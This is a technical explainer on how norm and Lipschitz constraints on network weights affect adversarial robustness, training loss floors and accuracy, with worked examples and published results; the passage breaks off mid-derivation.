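# Norm constraints on network weights: why tight limits hold up training and cost accuracy in the pursuit of adversarial robustness

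## What is a norm constraint on weights, and why should it make a network harder to fool?

A norm constraint on a neural network is an upper limit on the size of its weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers use such limits for several purposes, but the best-known is defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. If the matrices are small, a small change in the input can produce only a small change in the output, which seldom alters the network's answer. But a network needs some sensitivity to tell one kind of input from another, and a limit that removes too much of it leaves the network unable to fit its training data.

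### What an attack exploits

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and sets every negative entry of the result to zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the prediction is right.

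Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training images. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If z is the vector of logits and y the correct class, then

loss = −z_y + log(Σ_j exp(z_j)),

where the sum runs over all classes. With only two classes and a margin m, the formula reduces to log(1 + exp(−m)), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. The loss never quite reaches zero. It keeps falling as long as the margin keeps growing.

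Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is invisible to a person, yet the network labelled a whole set of altered pictures as ostriches. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 1, enough to make the digits hard for a person to read, still left about half of them correctly labelled. An attack's success therefore depends much more on the direction of the change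 than on its size, so a defence has to deal with the worst direction.

To compare defences, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. Here the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, correctly classified 92.95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under a strong attack with ε = 0.5, its accuracy fell to 0.28%. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of length 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by less than a hundredth of its range.

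### How far a stack of layers can stretch a change

The Lipschitz constant of a network, L, is the smallest number for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where F(x) is the vector of logits. It is the network's worst-case gain: move the input by a distance r, and the logits move by at most L·r.

For a single matrix W, the corresponding quantity is the spectral norm, written here as ‖W‖. It is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. A whole layer can't stretch a change in its input by more than this factor. If the input changes by r, the product with W changes by W·r, whose length is at most ‖W‖ times the length of r. The bias cancels because it is the same before and after the change. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which can bring two numbers closer together but never push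 them apart.

Layers in a stack pass the change along. After the first layer its length is at most ‖W₁‖·‖r‖, after the second at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖·‖r‖, and so on to the last layer K. This gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

The same scheme works for convolutions, because a convolution is a matrix multiplication that reuses the same weights at every position, though its spectral norm takes more work to compute. When two branches of a network add their outputs, their Lipschitz constants add too. The scheme does not work for the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models. These layers multiply the input by itself, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

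The bound is a product, so it grows quickly with depth when the layers' norms exceed 1. Szegedy and colleagues computed the bound for each of AlexNet's eight layers and found values between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, so the bound does not rule out a jump of hundreds in the logits after a change of length 0.001 in the input. If each layer had a norm of 1, the product would be 1. Limiting each layer separately is appealing because the limits are easy to check and together they bound the whole network's sensitivity.

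The bound can be far above the true L, however. The two are equal only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out along the direction that the next layer stretches most, and trained layers rarely line up this way. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, so it is impractical for a large network. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, estimated the gap by comparing their layer-by-layer bound with the steepest slope they could find. The bound was about 40 times that slope in a small network with ordinary training, but only 1.42 times in a network of the same design trained with the bound in its loss.

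As Szegedy and colleagues pointed out, a large product therefore does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one rules them out. How small it must be depends on the margin.

### From the bound to a certificate

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly with margin M, and an attacker adds a perturbation of length r. The vector of logits moves by at most L·r. What the attacker needs is for some rival class to overtake the correct one, and the most efficient way to spend a movement of length L·r is to divide it equally: the correct logit falls by L·r/√2 and the rival's rises by L·r/√2. The lead then shrinks by √2·L·r. No other division does better, so the prediction cannot change as long as

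r < M / (√2 · L).

This radius is the certificate that Tsuzuku and colleagues set out, and most later work on networks with a known L relies on it. Evaluating it takes very little computation, since one pass through the network gives the margin and L is the same for every image. The factor √2 is specific to the ℓ2 norm; the same argument applies to other ways of measuring a perturbation, with a different factor.

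For example, suppose a network has two weight matrices with spectral norms 3 and 2, a ReLU between them and no biases, and its margin on some image is 3. By the product bound, L is at most 6, so the certified radius is 3/(√2·6), or about 0.35. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 2.55, which is not enough to change the prediction. With a budget of 0.5, the bound allows a reduction of up to 4.24, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attack of that size could still fail, because 6 is only an upper bound on L.

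Shrinking the weights of a finished network without biases so that both norms are 1 does not change the radius. Dividing the first matrix by 3 and the second by 2 divides every logit by 6, so the margin drops from 3 to 0.5 and the radius is still 0.35. If the margin had stayed at 3, the radius would have grown to about 2.1. A norm constraint can therefore help only if training under it produces a different network, one whose margins are large relative to its L.

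Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a single CIFAR-10 photograph, and the one with the larger margin was easier to fool. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified the photograph with a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with L held at 1 had a smaller margin but a certified radius of about 0.24.

A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently takes a cat for a dog may be provably stable in its mistake. The certificate is also valid only if L really is an upper bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls a certifier "sound" only if it never passes a non-robust input as robust. Power iteration, the most common method of estimating a spectral norm, can make a certifier unsound. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix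 and its transpose, and its estimate approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in one widely used certifier. The program reported 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for an even larger share.

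### Two ways of measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has perturbed. For robustness there are two measures, and they err in opposite directions.

One way to measure robustness is to attack the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and stays within the budget. AutoAttack combines several attacks. The network's empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attack. This number is either accurate or too high, because a better search might have found adversarial examples that the attack missed. One defence after another withstood the attacks available at the time, then failed against newer ones. The standard empirical defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs perturbed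 to raise its loss. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that such training may work well but comes without a formal guarantee.

The other measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. It errs on the low side because a safe input may not be certified if the bound on L is too high. Chiron and colleagues state that, at the same ε, certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

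How tightly the two numbers bound the true distance depends on the network. In the small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, while their attack needed a median distance of 0.97 to change a label. The true median lay between those values, which differ by a factor of about 80. In the network trained for certification, the median certified radius was 1.02, and the attack typically succeeded at 1.72 times the certified distance. The second network's median certified radius was therefore larger than the median distance at which the attack fooled the first. This is good evidence that controlling L during training can make a network more robust, and not only make its robustness easier to prove, although it comes from one small network and an attack weaker than later ones.

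### Where the limit can be imposed

The mildest method adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the weight matrices or, in one well-known version, with their distance from an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, is the oldest example. Training balances this penalty against the classification loss, so the penalty pushes the norms down without guaranteeing any particular value.

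With projection, the optimiser updates the matrix as usual at each training step, even if the result exceeds the limit. A second operation then replaces the result with a nearby matrix that respects the limit, for instance by lowering every singular value above the limit to the limit itself. Exact projection takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so many implementations use an approximation that leaves the norms close to the limit.

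A parametrisation builds the limit into the network. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, but the layer multiplies its input by a transformed version of θ, such as θ divided by its spectral norm. The layer's matrix satisfies the limit whatever value θ takes, provided the program computes the norm accurately. Ordinary gradient descent works on θ, but the transformation adds computation because it runs in every layer at every training step.

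Finally, the optimiser can enforce the limit. The matrices start inside the permitted set, typically the orthogonal matrices, which form a curved surface in the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step would move them off that surface, so the optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from it and then moves the matrices along the surface. According to Brau and colleagues, this works for plain matrices, but nobody has yet found a version that acts directly on convolution kernels.

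### The first claim, and what "tight" means

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that penalising each layer's Lipschitz bound might help, but they did not try it. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues at Facebook AI Research first turned the idea into a practical defence in *Parseval Networks* (2017). After each training step, they nudged every hidden layer's weight matrix towards one with orthonormal rows, which kept its singular values close to a fixed value and the layer's Lipschitz constant close to 1.

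Their results suggested that a network could become more robust without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network reached a clean accuracy of 96.28%, against 95.63% for the ordinary network. Under attack, with perturbations about a hundredth of the length of the image vector, it scored 81.76% against 76.62%. However, the attack was FGSM, which takes only one step. A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues repeated the comparison on photographs of house numbers, using an attack of 100 steps. At a perturbation size of 0.2, the Parseval network scored 71.35% and a network with plain weight decay scored 72.38%. Their accuracies on clean images were nearly equal, at 98.30% and 98.31%.

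Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel between layers by a factor learned in training. If the weight matrices have to stay small, these factors can grow and restore the gain that the constraint removed. If they are right, the constraint limited the matrices but barely limited the network, which would explain why it neither reduced accuracy nor improved robustness against the stronger attack. The early claim is therefore weak evidence that a real limit on L leaves accuracy intact.

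It also shows why the bare number in a constraint reveals little about its severity. A spectral norm of 1 per layer may bind hard in one network and hardly at all in another. The useful distinction is one of effect. A constraint is tight if it keeps the training loss well above the level that the same network reaches without it. Loosening it can mean permitting larger norms, tolerating violations, or applying the limit only in some places. There is also an indirect way: multiply the logits by a constant inside the loss. This factor is the temperature, τ, and a larger τ acts like a larger permitted L. (Some authors divide by the temperature instead, which reverses its direction.)

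In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested what was in effect a tight norm constraint, though they didn't call it a constraint. They trained three linear classifiers on MNIST with increasing weight decay. With the weakest setting, an average distortion of 0.062 was enough to make the classifier fail on every training image, and its training error on unaltered digits was 6.7%. With a setting ten thousand times stronger, the attacker needed an average distortion of 0.14, but the training error rose to 21.2%.

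## Why does a tight constraint put a floor under the training loss?

Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers made more training errors under stronger weight decay, although the digits and the architecture stayed the same. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling only as long as the margins grow, and a limit on the weights also limits the margins, so the loss stops at some level above zero. Under a tight limit, the network with the lowest loss may make more errors than another network within the same limit, which would explain the extra training errors.

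### Without a limit, the weights keep growing

With two classes, the difference between the two logits, f(x), is enough to describe the output. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The network predicts the positive class when f(x) is above zero, the margin is y·f(x), and the loss on one example is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). In the two-class examples below, L is the Lipschitz constant of f itself, so the factor √2 drops out of the certificate and the certified radius is |f(x)|/L.

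*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show what happens without a limit on the weights. The training set has two points on a line, a negative at −1 and a positive at +1, and the classifier is f(x) = W·x + b. Any positive W with b = 0 classifies both points correctly, with an average loss of log(1 + exp(−W)). This loss is 0.313 at W = 1, 0.007 at W = 5 and 0.00005 at W = 10. A larger W always gives a lower loss, so no finite W minimises it.

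Gradient descent slows down along this path because the slope of the loss with respect to W, −1/(1 + exp(W)), shrinks in size almost exponentially as W grows. If W starts at 0 and the steps are small, then W + exp(W) = t + 1 after a training time t (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), so W is about 4.6 at t = 100 and about 9.2 at t = 10,000. Béthune and colleagues think this slowness, together with rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, is a large part of why most practitioners never noticed that the minimum doesn't exist.

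Deep networks behave the same way. If training drives the average loss towards zero on a data set that contains both classes, the loss on each example must also go to zero, so f goes to plus infinity on every positive example and to minus infinity on every negative one. The distance between the examples is fixed, so the slope of f between them grows without bound, and so does L. Since L is at most the product of the layers' norms, the norm of at least one weight matrix must also grow without bound.

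Béthune and colleagues proved this and also tested for it in a small convolutional network on MNIST. Accuracy on held-out digits was above 98% after the first pass through the training data and stayed near 99% from then on, but the largest spectral norm among the layers grew about fivefold over 25 passes. The growth was worse with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each weight, than with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Almost all of this growth only raised the network's confidence in answers that were already right.

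### The floor for two points

A norm constraint stops the growth. To see where the loss then ends up, take one positive and one negative example at distance d and any classifier f that is L-Lipschitz. Call the two margins m₊ and m₋. Because f can change by at most L·d between the two points, the margins satisfy

m₊ + m₋ ≤ L·d.

Whatever one example gains beyond half of this total, the other has to give up. The loss log(1 + exp(−m)) is a convex function of the margin, so the average of its values at two margins is at least its value at the average margin. It is also a decreasing function, and the average margin is at most L·d/2. Together these facts give

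average loss ≥ log(1 + exp(−(m₊ + m₋)/2)) ≥ log(1 + exp(−L·d/2)).

The bound is exact because a linear function of slope L that crosses zero halfway between the two points gives each a margin of L·d/2, and its loss equals the floor.

| L | Floor at d = 0.5 | Floor at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.681 | 0.644 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.387 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.00005 |

A classifier that outputs zero for every input has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. At L = 1 and d = 0.5, the best permitted classifier gets both points right, but its loss is only about a sixth lower. At L = 10 and d = 2, the constraint has almost no effect on the loss.

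Only the product L·d enters the formula, so the same L can be severe or harmless depending on the units of the input. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes every distance 255 times larger, which loosens the constraint L = 1 by the same factor. Béthune and colleagues scaled CIFAR-10 from 0 to 1 in one experiment and from 0 to 256 in another. A reported L is therefore hard to interpret without the input scale.

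Depth also matters, because the layers' limits multiply. With 20 layers, a limit of 1.1 on each spectral norm allows an L of up to 6.7, which puts the floor at 0.001 for points at distance 2. Lowering each limit to 0.9 reduces the maximum L to 0.12 and raises the floor to 0.634. The real floor is often higher, because the product bound usually exceeds the true L. Even a network whose layers all sit at their limits may be less steep than the product allows.

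The argument extends to a whole training set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If each positive example is matched with a different negative one, the average loss over the set is at least the average of the pairs' floors. Any such matching gives a valid bound, and matching near neighbours gives the highest bounds. A few pairs of very similar images with different labels hardly raise the average, but each such pair has a loss close to log 2 under any moderate L.

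With more than two classes, the loss on an example is at least log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the lead of the correct logit over one chosen rival. If L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, as in the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the lead can change by up to √2·L·d between two examples a distance d apart. If the two examples belong to different classes, the floor becomes log(1 + exp(−L·d/√2)). At L = 1 and d = 0.5 this is 0.532, slightly below the two-class floor of 0.576.

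### What the optimiser does at the limit

A network without biases, with ReLU between its layers, has a convenient property. Multiplying one of its weight matrices by 1 + s, for a small positive s, multiplies f(x) by 1 + s for every input. The loss then changes at the rate

−(average of m/(1 + exp(m)) over the training examples)

per unit of s. If the network classifies every example correctly, all the margins are positive and the rate is negative, so enlarging the matrix lowers the loss. Examples that the network gets wrong contribute with the opposite sign. A network with many large errors may therefore shrink its weights for a while, but once most answers are right the gradient step keeps pushing the weights outward.

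Projection then brings the weights back to the limit. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, write out both halves of such a training step for a network that injects random noise into its last hidden layer. Their training objective includes a term that could improve simply because the weights get bigger, so they too needed some way to hold the weights down. One of the two methods they tried was this update:

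u = θ − α·(gradient of the loss at θ)

new θ = the permitted point closest to u,

where α is the learning rate. If θ is a vector that may be no longer than γ, the closest permitted point is u divided by max(1, ‖u‖/γ), which leaves a short vector alone and scales a long one back to length γ.

When a weight vector is at its norm limit, the descent step has one part that points straight outward, with size α·p, and another at right angles to it, with size α·q. The outward part lengthens the vector by about α·p, and the projection then removes almost exactly that much. The sideways part remains, so training can still turn the vector towards better directions but can't make it longer. The vector stops changing when no sideways part is left, at which point the gradient is still nonzero and points exactly along the weights.

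The two-point example shows this in one dimension, where W can't move sideways along the limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient at W = 1 is −0.269, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves W to 1.027, and the projection moves it back to 1. Every later step does the same, so the loss stays at 0.313 however long training runs. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because W = 1 already gives the lowest loss the limit allows.

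The remaining gradient shows how much the loss would fall if the limit were raised slightly. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.287, close to what the gradient of −0.269 predicts. At a limit of 10, W also ends at the limit, but the gradient is only −0.00005, so a higher limit would lower the loss by almost nothing. Weights at their maximum are therefore poor evidence that a constraint is tight, and it is better to look for a large outward gradient at the end of training.

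Projection under a spectral norm limit caps each singular value separately. If a step changes the singular values of a matrix from 1 and 0.6 to 1.1 and 0.65, a projection with limit 1 reduces the 1.1 to 1 and leaves the 0.65 unchanged. Singular values below the limit can still grow, so the loss may keep falling slowly after the largest one has stopped growing.

Béthune and colleagues see a benefit in margins staying finite. In an unconstrained network, an example with a very large margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient. They show that under a limit on L, the magnitude of the derivative of the loss with respect to f(x) at the minimum stays above a fixed positive value for every training example. They add that these derivatives cancel on average, so training near the minimum should be noisy. The cancellation applies when all outputs shift together, as when the last bias changes,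 but not to weights at an active limit. In the two-point example, the two derivatives are −0.269 and +0.269, so the gradient for the bias b is zero, but the gradient for W is still −0.269.

### The constrained minimum exists, and it is above zero

For real data, unlike for two points on a line, nobody can write down the best L-Lipschitz function, but Béthune and colleagues prove that one exists. On any closed and bounded region of inputs, such as the set of all images with pixel values in a fixed range, at least one 1-Lipschitz function attains the lowest expected cross-entropy possible for 1-Lipschitz functions.

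The proof takes a sequence of permitted functions whose losses approach the lowest possible value and shows that the sequence is bounded. Let D be the largest distance between two inputs. If a function in the sequence exceeded 2·L·D in size at some input, it would be at least L·D in size everywhere, because it can't change faster than L. It would then have the same sign for all inputs and misclassify one whole class by a large amount. Ever larger functions would drive up the loss, so the sequence must be bounded. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, it then has a subsequence that converges to a permitted function, and this function attains the minimum.

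The minimum loss is above zero because the same bound on size keeps the margin finite, and a finite margin always leaves some loss. The theorem covers all Lipschitz functions, but a particular network can compute only some of them, so its minimum loss is at least as high as the theoretical one and may be considerably higher.

A floor under the loss also limits the probabilities that a network can output. In the two-point example with d = 0.5, the best classifier gives the correct class a probability of 56% at L = 1 and 92% at L = 10. Chiron and colleagues found the same effect in real networks when they compared each network's average confidence, the probability it gives to its own prediction, with its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. With L = 1 the network was right 63.1% of the time, but its confidence was 23 points lower, at about 40%. With L = 16 the gap was 3.2 points, and with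 L = 128 the network was over-confident by 5.5 points.

These figures also give lower bounds on the test loss. The probability of the correct class is never higher than the highest probability in the output, so an average confidence of 40% implies an average cross-entropy of at least −log 0.40, or 0.91. The same calculation gives only 0.19 for the network with L = 16. These bounds don't measure the training loss, but Chiron and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to both losses. Where the correct label changes abruptly between similar images, a function with a small L can't change its output as quickly, so it spreads probability over several classes. The researchers also found that the network with L = 1 was best calibrated after they multiplied its logits by about 1.85. Its logits were too small for its accuracy, as one would expect if the limit was holding them down.

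### How the floor turns into wrong answers

Low confidence doesn't have to reduce accuracy, since dividing every logit by the same number raises the loss without changing any prediction. But training under a limit searches for the permitted function with the lowest loss, rather than shrinking the best unconstrained classifier. The lowest-loss function may make errors that another permitted function avoids.

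This can happen with just three points on a line. Suppose positive examples at −1 and +1 each make up 45% of the training data, and a negative example at 0 makes up the remaining 10%. The function f(x) = |x| − ½ is 1-Lipschitz and classifies every point correctly with a margin of 0.5. Its loss is 0.474.

To find the lowest loss under a limit L, let c be the output at 0. Raising the output at the positive points always lowers the loss, so the best function has the value c + L at both of them. What remains is to choose c, which shifts all three outputs up or down together. The loss is

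0.9·log(1 + exp(−(c + L))) + 0.1·log(1 + exp(c)),

and it is lowest where the pull of the positives upward equals the pull of the negative downward:

0.9/(1 + exp(c + L)) = 0.1/(1 + exp(−c)).

The classifier gets the negative example right only if c is below zero. At c = 0, the right-hand side is 0.05 and the left-hand side is 0.9/(1 + exp(L)). The two are equal when exp(L) = 17, or L = ln 17 ≈ 2.83. For any smaller L, the left-hand side is larger at c = 0, so c ends up above zero and the classifier gets the negative example wrong.

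| L | Output at −1 and +1 | Output at 0 | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 0.240 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.138 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.89 | −0.11 | 0.113 | 100% |
| 5 | 3.71 | −1.29 | 0.046 | 100% |

At L = 1, the function with the lowest loss has half the loss of |x| − ½ but is ten percentage points less accurate. The lowest loss that any function separating the data can approach is 0.351, with the output at 0 just under zero. Even a constant output that predicts "positive" for every input has a lower loss, 0.325. Minimising cross-entropy therefore leads to a classifier that makes errors, and a longer training run or a better optimiser would only bring the model closer to it.

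Cross-entropy normally corrects such errors through the weight it gives each example in the gradient. This weight is 1/(1 + exp(m)), the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. It is close to 1 for a confident error and close to 0 for a confident correct answer, so as the network learns some examples, those it still gets wrong make up more of the gradient. With L = 1, the outputs of neighbouring points can't differ by enough for this to work. At the minimum of the loss, the negative example has a weight of 0.79 and each positive one 0.088. The negative example's weight is about nine times larger, which is only enough to balance the positives, since they outnumber it nine to one.

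The first examples to suffer are rare ones that lie close to a more common class. If the negative example makes up a share r of the data and sits at distance d from the positives, the classifier gets it right only when

L·d > ln(2/r − 3).

When the share falls from 10% to 1%, the smallest sufficient L at d = 1 rises from 2.83 to 5.28. Distance has a much stronger effect, since reducing d to 0.1 at a share of 10% raises the required L to over 28. Average accuracy can hide such losses because, by construction, they fall on small groups.

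Robust accuracy counts only examples that the network classifies correctly, so it drops too. At L = 5, the decision boundary in the example lies 0.26 away from the negative point. An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't change any prediction, so robust accuracy is 100%. At L = 1, the network misclassifies the negative point even without an attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed 90% at any budget. In this case the looser constraint gives the more robust classifier. However, the example favors loose constraints because it has one input dimension and no noise, whereas an attacker on images can search thousands of directions.

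Béthune and colleagues found the same pattern with a trained network. Each of their two classes had two bell-shaped clusters, one with 90% of the class's examples and the other with 10%. They kept the network 1-Lipschitz and varied the temperature τ. With a high τ, which acts like a larger L, the network fitted all the clusters, but with a low τ it fitted only the large ones. Leaving out a small cluster is sometimes right, since one on the wrong side may consist of labelling errors, but nothing in the loss distinguishes such errors from rare but real examples.

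### The limit of very small L

As L shrinks, the outputs of a classifier trained on two equally common classes get close to zero. For margins near zero,

log(1 + exp(−m)) ≈ log 2 − m/2.

The loss is now linear in the margin, so each unit of margin lowers it by the same amount, whether the example was wrong, barely right or far on the correct side. Minimising the loss therefore means maximising the average margin, and errors no longer get more weight than other examples.

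When the two classes are equally common, maximising the average margin means maximising the difference between f's average over the positives and its average over the negatives. In optimal transport theory, the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance the positive examples would have to move to match the distribution of the negatives. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the largest difference in averages that an L-Lipschitz function can achieve is L·W₁. The function that achieves it is called the critic, after its role in Wasserstein GANs, which are image generators trained by competing against such a function.

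By the same convexity argument as for two points, the average loss of any L-Lipschitz classifier over a whole data set with two equally common classes is at least log(1 + exp(−L·W₁/2)). For small L, both this floor and the critic's loss are approximately log 2 − L·W₁/4. With a single point in each class, W₁ is the distance d.

The critic can be a very poor classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove that its error can be arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes don't overlap. Their construction alternates the classes along a line, for example with negatives at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and positives at 3, 7, 11 and so on. The matching with the least total distance pairs each negative with the positive 3 units to its right, so a critic with L = 1 has to rise by 3 across each pair. The next negative is only 1 unit further on, so the critic can fall by at most 1 before it has to rise again.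 Because the critic rises overall, any threshold for predicting "positive" puts nearly everything on the left below it and nearly everything on the right above it. With 20 points in each class, the best threshold gets 21 of the 40 right, or 52.5%. Yet a 1-Lipschitz function with the value −½ at every negative and +½ at every positive would get all of them right, and such a function exists because points of opposite class are never less than 1 apart.

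Real images are not arranged like this, so the construction proves only that there is no general guarantee. The limit is simpler if one class is more common than the other. In the three-point example, all the outputs approach ln 9, or about 2.2, as L goes to zero, so the classifier predicts the majority class for every input.

By one measure, though, the critic is the most robust classifier possible. Béthune and colleagues define the mean certifiable robustness of a 1-Lipschitz classifier as the average of its certified radii, with a minus sign for examples it gets wrong. This equals the average margin, so the critic maximises it by definition when the two classes are equally common. The three-point example shows that this average can be very misleading. After dividing the outputs by L to turn them into distances, the score is 1.97 for the classifier with L = 1 and 0.69 for the one with L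 = 5. The first scores higher because it predicts "positive" everywhere between −1 and +1, which puts the decision boundary far from the positives but misclassifies the negative. Certified accuracy at a stated budget doesn't favour this classifier in the same way, because extra distance beyond the budget doesn't raise the accuracy.

### A loss that can reach zero

The floor comes from combining a norm limit with cross-entropy. The hinge loss, max(0, m₀ − m), is by contrast zero for every example whose margin m reaches a required value m₀. Once all the examples reach it, the gradient is also zero, and the loss no longer drives the weights to grow.

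Whether a limited network can get there depends on how far apart the classes are. Two examples of opposite class at distance d need margins that add up to 2·m₀, and an L-Lipschitz function can supply at most L·d. If the closest such pair in the data is d apart, some L-Lipschitz function reaches zero loss exactly when

m₀ ≤ L·d/2.

For classes separated by d and L = 1, Béthune and colleagues recommend in their main text setting the required margin to d. This is twice the correct value, d/2. Their own proof uses the fact that confidently classified points of opposite class are at least 2·m₀ apart.

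In the three-point example with L = 1, the closest pair is 1 apart, so the largest required margin m₀ that all three points can meet is 0.5. At m₀ = 0.5, |x| − ½ has zero loss and 100% accuracy, whereas cross-entropy misclassified the negative under the same limit. At m₀ = 0.75, the lowest loss is 0.05 because the negative falls short of the required margin, but all three predictions are still correct. At m₀ = 2, the requirement is so large for L that the best function has the value 2 at the positives and 1 at the negative. It misclassifies the negative, as cross-entropy did, and accuracy is again 90%. The hinge loss also improves robustness only under the limit, because an unconstrained network can reach any required margin by enlarging its weights, without moving its decision boundary away from the data.

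## Does the constraint limit what the network can classify, or only its loss?

In the three-point example with L = 1, minimising cross-entropy led to a classifier that makes an error, although the permitted function |x| − ½ makes none. Béthune and colleagues argue that, in general, a limit on L rules out no classifier and the errors come from the loss. Other researchers have found simple functions with L = 1 that a network can't compute if each of its layers has a norm limit of 1. The two claims are compatible because Béthune and colleagues consider all functions within the limit on L, including those that such a network can't compute.

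### A limit on L allows any decision boundary

Dividing the logits of a trained network g by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network f = g/L with Lipschitz constant 1. The highest logit is still the highest, so f assigns every input to the same class as g. The two networks are therefore equally accurate, and the same adversarial perturbations fool both. The loss does change, because every margin is divided by L. The argument doesn't apply to regression, where the output itself is the prediction.

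Béthune and colleagues also prove a version that starts from the decision boundary instead of a network. Suppose the inputs that a classifier labels positive and those it labels negative each form a closed set. The signed distance function gives each point its distance to the boundary between the two sets, counted as positive on the positive side and negative on the negative side. This function has L = 1 whatever the shape of the boundary. A step of length r on one side of the boundary can't change the distance to it by more than r, and if the step crosses the boundary, the distances from its two endpoints to the boundary add up to at most r. With several classes, the logit of class k is the distance to the boundary inside the region of class k and zero everywhere else.

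The function |x| − ½ is the signed distance function for boundaries at −½ and +½. Its absolute value at x is the distance to the nearest input with a different label, so no other 1-Lipschitz function gives larger certificates for the same decisions. As Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate understates that distance if the score rises less steeply than the distance does.

In a practical test, Béthune and colleagues used the fourth iteration of the Koch snowflake, a fractal with a very jagged outline. They trained a small 1-Lipschitz network on the signed distances to the outline at 160,000 pixels until its mean error was below 1. The network's boundary followed the outline.

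### Random labels

Their stronger test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so a network could only learn the training set by memorising it. The network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units each and a normalised output layer, and their upper bound on its L was 1.002. After 250 passes through the data, it predicted the random label for 99.96% of the training images. Its accuracy on held-out images was 1%, the same as guessing.

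The experiment shows that L = 1 does not by itself prevent a network from fitting difficult data. The researchers trained with a temperature of τ = 256, which multiplied the network's margins by 256 in the loss, so the constraint was effectively loose even though L was 1. The result shows what a 1-Lipschitz network can classify, but not what training with ordinary cross-entropy at τ = 1 would have found.

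A second run used a different loss, which combines a term that favors a large average margin with a heavily weighted hinge loss whose required margin is 36/255, or about 0.14. Training accuracy was again high, at 99.8%. Robust accuracy on the training images, for perturbations of up to 0.14, was 91%, compared with 38.2% after training with cross-entropy. Both runs used the same architecture and bound on L, so the difference came from the loss and its settings.

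Béthune and colleagues explain that a classifier can be highly robust even on randomly labeled training images, because it can protect each one against changes of up to half the distance to the nearest image with a different label. We therefore can't infer accuracy on new images from robustness on training images.

### The same argument, layer by layer

Dividing the output by L makes the whole function 1-Lipschitz, but a norm constraint applies to each weight matrix separately. For ReLU networks the argument can be repaired. ReLU has the property that relu(c·x) = c·relu(x) for any positive c, so a factor applied in one layer passes unchanged through the rest. Replace each matrix and each bias by

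W_i / ‖W_i‖ and b_i / (‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_i‖).

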